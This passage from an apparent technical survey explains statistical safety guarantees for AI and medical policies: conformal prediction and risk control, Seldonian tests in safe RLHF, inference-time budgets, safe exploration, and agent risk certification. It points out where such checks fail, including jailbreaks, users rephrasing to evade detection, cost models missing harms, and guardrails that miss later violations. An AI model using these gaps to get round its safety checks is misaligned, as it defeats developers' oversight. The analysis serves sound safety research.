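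For sequences, the weights cause the same problem as before. The next patient's error is unknown, so the method must count it as a possible miss with weight w. If the n records have a total weight of about n, a finite 90% interval requires w/(n + w) to be at most 10%, so n must be at least 9w. For a single high dose, w is 4 and 36 records are enough. For ten high doses in a row, w is 4¹⁰ and the hospital needs about 9.4 million records.

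The weights also have to be accurate. In tests by Mandyam and colleagues, small errors in the assumed probabilities for the old policy made conformal intervals miss far more often.

Adaptive methods don't use these probabilities. They watch for misses and adjust the miss rate used to calculate the next margin:

αₖ₊₁ = αₖ + η(α − eₖ),

where eₖ is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise, and η is a learning rate. With a target of 10% and η = 0.05, each correct interval raises αₖ by 0.005, which makes the next interval narrower. Each miss lowers it by 0.045. If αₖ starts at 10% and the interval becomes infinitely wide whenever αₖ is zero or less, adding up the updates shows that at most 10.3% of intervals miss over 1,000 days, whatever the data.

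But this bound doesn't restrict when the misses happen. If the model's errors are tiny for 160 days, αₖ climbs to 90% and the intervals become very narrow, so the next 20 intervals could all miss. Prinster and colleagues note that decision-making methods based on such updates bound only the long-run average risk.

Zhou and colleagues use the adaptive version to keep a robot inside a safe region while it learns. Their rule limits the fraction of its distance from danger that the robot can lose in one step. If the same rule were applied to a patient's blood glucose with a limit of one half, a patient at 130 mg/dl, 60 above the danger level of 70, would have to stay at or above 100 after the next dose. With a margin of 22, the model must predict at least 122.

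They state that the rule holds with probability at least 1−α at each step, but their proof takes this probability from ordinary conformal prediction, which requires exchangeable errors. They use the adaptive update precisely because errors in a moving system may not be exchangeable. Even if the claim were true, the risk would build up from step to step.

### Holding a new policy near a safe one

Prinster and colleagues use past data to decide how far a new policy may depart from a safe one. They start with a safe policy π₀, whose rate of harm is within the user's limit α, and an optimised policy π₁ that nobody has tested. The policy they deploy takes action a in state s with a probability proportional to

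min(π₁(a|s), βπ₀(a|s)).

A small β keeps the policy close to π₀, and a large one lets it follow π₁. In the dosing example, suppose 2% of low doses and 10% of high doses cause a severe low.

| β | Low dose | High dose | Patients with a severe low |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 (safe policy) | 80% | 20% | 3.6% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 6.0% |
| 2 | 33% | 67% | 7.3% |
| 4 (new policy) | 20% | 80% | 8.4% |

The hospital doesn't know the last column, so it estimates that column by reweighting the safe policy's records. To be cautious, it adds an imaginary patient who has a severe low and the largest possible weight. It then raises β from its smallest value and stops before the estimate first exceeds α.

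Suppose the hospital has 1,000 records, in which 16 of 800 patients on low doses and 20 of 200 on high doses had a severe low. With a limit of 7%, the search stops at a β of about 1.44, and the hospital gives the high dose 59% of the time. Without the imaginary patient, it would give the high dose 62.5% of the time.

Starting from the safe end matters because the rate of harm may not rise steadily with β. Standard conformal risk control, which extends conformal prediction from misses to other losses, starts from the bold end and stops at the first setting that looks safe. If harm rises and falls as β changes, that setting may look safe only by chance.

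The method also works for language models, even though they have too many possible answers to add up all the probabilities. The system draws an action from the new policy, decides at random whether to accept it, and draws again if it rejects it. In the example, it would accept every low dose and 36% of the high ones. A user can change the risk limit without retraining either policy.

The guarantee for each round t is

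E[loss in round t] ≤ α + max(α, B − α) · ε,

where B is the largest possible loss and ε is the average relative change in β when one record replaces another. If ε is 1%, a limit of 7% becomes 7.93%. The theorem assumes that the safe policy really meets the limit and that the mix of patients doesn't change. It also requires exact weights, which depend on every order in which the past data could have arrived and take too long to compute. The implementation approximates them, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover it.

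The weights account for how the learner's earlier policies shaped its data, which ordinary conformal prediction cannot do. But each action is still a single decision in a situation drawn from a fixed distribution. If today's dose changes the patient's state tomorrow, the hospital has to treat the whole course of treatment as one action, and the weights again become products over many days.

A Seldonian algorithm guarantees that the policy it returns meets the limit with probability at least 1−δ. Conformal policy control limits the average rate of harm over all the calibration data the hospital might have collected. Suppose ten hospitals use it with a limit of 7%. The average would meet the limit even if nine of them had a 5% rate of harm and the tenth had 25%. In return, the hospital can usually be less cautious. The method can also make an unsafe policy usable by constraining it, whereas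 a Seldonian safety test can only accept or reject it.

In one of several tasks, Prinster and colleagues filtered doubtful claims out of a language model's answers to medical questions to limit the share of false claims among those that remained. A stricter filter can raise this share. For example, if two of ten claims are false and the filter removes two true ones, the share rises from 20% to 25%. Their version of conformal risk control kept the average share over 25 random splits of the data at or below every target they tried. It also retained at least as many true claims as the alternatives.

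In another test, a learner chose which data to collect from three datasets, and conformal policy control kept its violations at the 20% limit. A third test used a small language model to design sequences resembling biological molecules. Without control, over 80% of its designs soon broke the rules for valid sequences. Violation limits somewhat above 60% slightly improved the best designs, probably because the model wasted fewer trials. A violation in these tests does little harm, so the tests do not show how the method performs with limits suitable for severe harm.

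### Certifying a language model's answers

Developers often train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, and the developer trains the model to give answers like the ones people preferred. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) combined this training with a Seldonian safety test.

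They use separate comparisons for helpfulness and harm. From the second kind, they train a cost model C, which gives each answer y to a prompt x a harm score. The model assumes that

Pr(people judge y more harmful than y′) = 1 / (1 + exp(C(x, y′) − C(x, y))).

If two answers differ by 2 points, for example, people should pick the higher-scoring one as more harmful 88% of the time.

Like Thomas and colleagues in 2015, Chittepu and colleagues set aside part of the data for a safety test. They use the rest to train the language model for helpfulness while keeping a cautious estimate of its average cost under a limit. The model passes the test if an upper bound on its average cost, computed with Student's t-test, is within the limit.

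With 4,000 test prompts, a standard deviation of 5 and δ = 10%, the bound is about 0.1 above the sample average, so the average must be about −0.1 or lower to meet a limit of zero. Chittepu and colleagues prove that, if the sample average is normally distributed, the algorithm returns a model over the limit with probability at most δ. They also describe a version that avoids this assumption by using Hoeffding's inequality.

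The guarantee applies only to the learned cost score, so it doesn't cover harms that the cost model overlooks. Comparisons also determine only differences in cost. Scores of 1 and 3 predict the same judgments as −9 and −7, so a limit of zero has no fixed meaning. Chittepu and colleagues leave out the training terms that Safe RLHF, the 2023 method they build on, uses to push harmful answers' scores up and harmless answers' scores down.

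As in constrained MDPs, a limit on the average also leaves room for rare but serious harm.

This theorem treats a prompt and its answer as one decision, however long the answer is, so it doesn't cover conversations in which one answer affects the next question. It also assumes that the mix of prompts stays the same after training. If answers cost −10 on average for ordinary prompts and 20 for hostile ones, raising the share of hostile prompts from 5% to 40% raises the overall average from −8.5 to 2. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that users may rephrase requests to evade detection.

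The experiments used three language models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. In 30 trials with 1,000 training examples each and δ = 10%, the method never returned an unsafe model. A method that failed 10% of the time would get through 30 trials without a failure only about 4% of the time. But every candidate passed the safety test, so the trials don't show that the test rejects unsafe models. The trials also used the learned cost model to define what counted as unsafe.

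Using 72,000 training examples, they compared the method with Safe RLHF once at each of five cost limits. The new method met all five limits, while Safe RLHF exceeded the two strictest. As a check that didn't depend on the cost model, they also had GPT-4 compare the two methods' answers to 100 new prompts. GPT-4 rated the new method's answer more harmless on 46 prompts and Safe RLHF's on 29, with 25 ties. This difference is borderline statistically significant.

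### Controlling an answer while the model writes it

A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so writing is a sequential decision problem. In *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) treat it as a constrained MDP. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token.

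This problem is easier than dosing in two ways. The effect of each action on the state is known exactly, because the new token is added to the text. The program can also discard a bad draft before anyone reads it, so no error is final until it sends the answer.

Ji and colleagues give each answer a budget for harm and add the remaining budget to the state. Ignoring discounting, if the budget is 10 units of harm and the text so far has used 6, a sentence that adds 5 would exceed it. Any answer that uses up its budget receives an infinite penalty.

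The safety theorem follows almost directly. A policy with any chance of using up the budget has an infinite expected penalty, so if the best policy has a finite one, it stays within the budget with probability 1. This guarantee is stronger than an ordinary limit on average cost because it applies to every answer. But the theorem assumes that such a policy exists and that the program has found it.

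The implemented program, InferenceGuard, uses a search that may not find the best policy. It writes several possible continuations, keeps the most promising, and repeats. In one version, a small neural network predicts whether each draft will end within the budget.

On a standard set of safety prompts, 91.04% of its answers stayed within the budget with Alpaca-7B, a model without safety training, and 100% did with Beaver-7B, a model with safety training. The Alpaca-7B failures show that "almost surely" applies to the ideal policy and not to the method as run. With Beaver-7B, the true failure rate could still be nearly 0.09% even if all 3,400 answers in the test set stayed within the budget.

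The proof holds for any measure of harm whose costs are never negative, but the experiments use a learned cost model, and the safety rates are the shares of answers that this model scores as safe. Ji and colleagues leave jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, to future work.

### Keeping every policy safe during training

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) address harm during RLHF training in *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. During training, people may see answers from many intermediate policies, including slightly altered ones tried only to see which changes help. Chen and colleagues require all of these policies to meet the safety limits.

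Their theory covers more than single answers. The state can include the earlier conversation and each response is an action, so the limits apply to expected harmlessness over a whole sequence of responses. A policy's safety margin is how far its expected harmlessness is above the required level. The algorithm maximises

expected helpfulness + η Σ log(margin),

where the sum covers all the safety limits and η is a small constant. As a margin shrinks, the logarithm pushes harder against reducing it further. The push is proportional to η/margin, so it is 50 times stronger at a margin of 0.01 than at 0.5. The algorithm also uses cautious estimates to limit each update, so that no update can remove more than half of any margin.

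All the estimates used in a given update are accurate with probability at least 1−δ. By the union bound, all the policies used over T updates are safe with probability at least 1−Tδ.

The proof defines harm through people's judgments rather than a learned cost model. It assumes that the chance of someone calling a conversation safe rises with its true harmlessness according to a known formula. This definition comes closer to actual harm, but if people consistently miss some kind of harm, the algorithm will miss it too. The theorem also requires a safe starting policy with a known margin, and a way to improve all nearly exhausted margins at once.

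The number of human judgments grows as

ε⁻⁸ + d⁵ε⁻⁷,

where ε is the tolerated loss of helpfulness and d is the number of adjustable parameters. With only eight parameters and ε = 0.1, this comes to about 330 billion judgments before constants and logarithms.

Chen and colleagues compared the algorithm with a Lagrangian method for human feedback, first on a small artificial problem and then on a language model with 3 billion parameters. In the language model, they adjusted only eight added parameters.

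| Test | Lagrangian method: unsafe policies | Lagrangian method: lowest margin | New method: unsafe policies | New method: lowest margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial problem, 64 judges per question | 66.6% | −0.118 | 0% | 0.052 |
| Artificial problem, 8 judges per question | 68.9% | −0.179 | 0% | 0.048 |
| Language model, 256 judges per question | 43.5% | −0.51 | 0% | 0.025 |

The new method raised the language model's helpfulness score from 2.39 to 2.74, while the Lagrangian method reached 2.94 by repeatedly breaking the limit.

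The language-model test is narrower than the theory because it treats each prompt and its answer as one decision, so it doesn't test safety over a conversation. The judgments were also simulated, based on the scores of learned reward and cost models. A full run of 300 updates uses about 157 million of these judgments, far more than a developer could collect from people.

### Agents that take many actions

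An AI agent that uses tools can send messages, change files or make purchases, and it can't always undo these actions. Several recent papers apply conformal methods to parts of this problem. *Conformal Constrained Policy Optimization for Cost-Effective LLM Agents* (2025) aims for reliable agents at low cost. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) addresses the risk of tool calls, and *ToolChain-CRC* (2026) addresses tools and information sources that change over time. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) considers the risk of whole trajectories.

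*Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) studies how many answers a language model can generate before one is unsafe. The method calibrates a lower bound on that number that is meant to hold 90% of the time. Such a guarantee is harder to give for an agent's actions than for repeated answers, because each action changes the situation in which the agent takes the next one.

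Checking actions one at a time does not close this gap. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) studied safeguards that predict the consequences of an agent's proposed action and warn the agent of possible violations. Even when the prediction for an individual action was verified as correct, violations occurred later in the run. There appears to be no proof yet of a limit on actual harm over a long series of tool-using actions in an unfamiliar environment.

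A developer can still treat each complete run as a single outcome, as the hospital did with whole courses of treatment. Suppose the developer deploys an agent only if it completes 999 test runs without harm. If the next run is exchangeable with the test runs, the chance that the developer deploys the agent and it then causes harm in that run is at most 0.1%. The calculation fails if later runs differ from the tests, for example because the agent gets a new tool or an attacker has studied its behavior.
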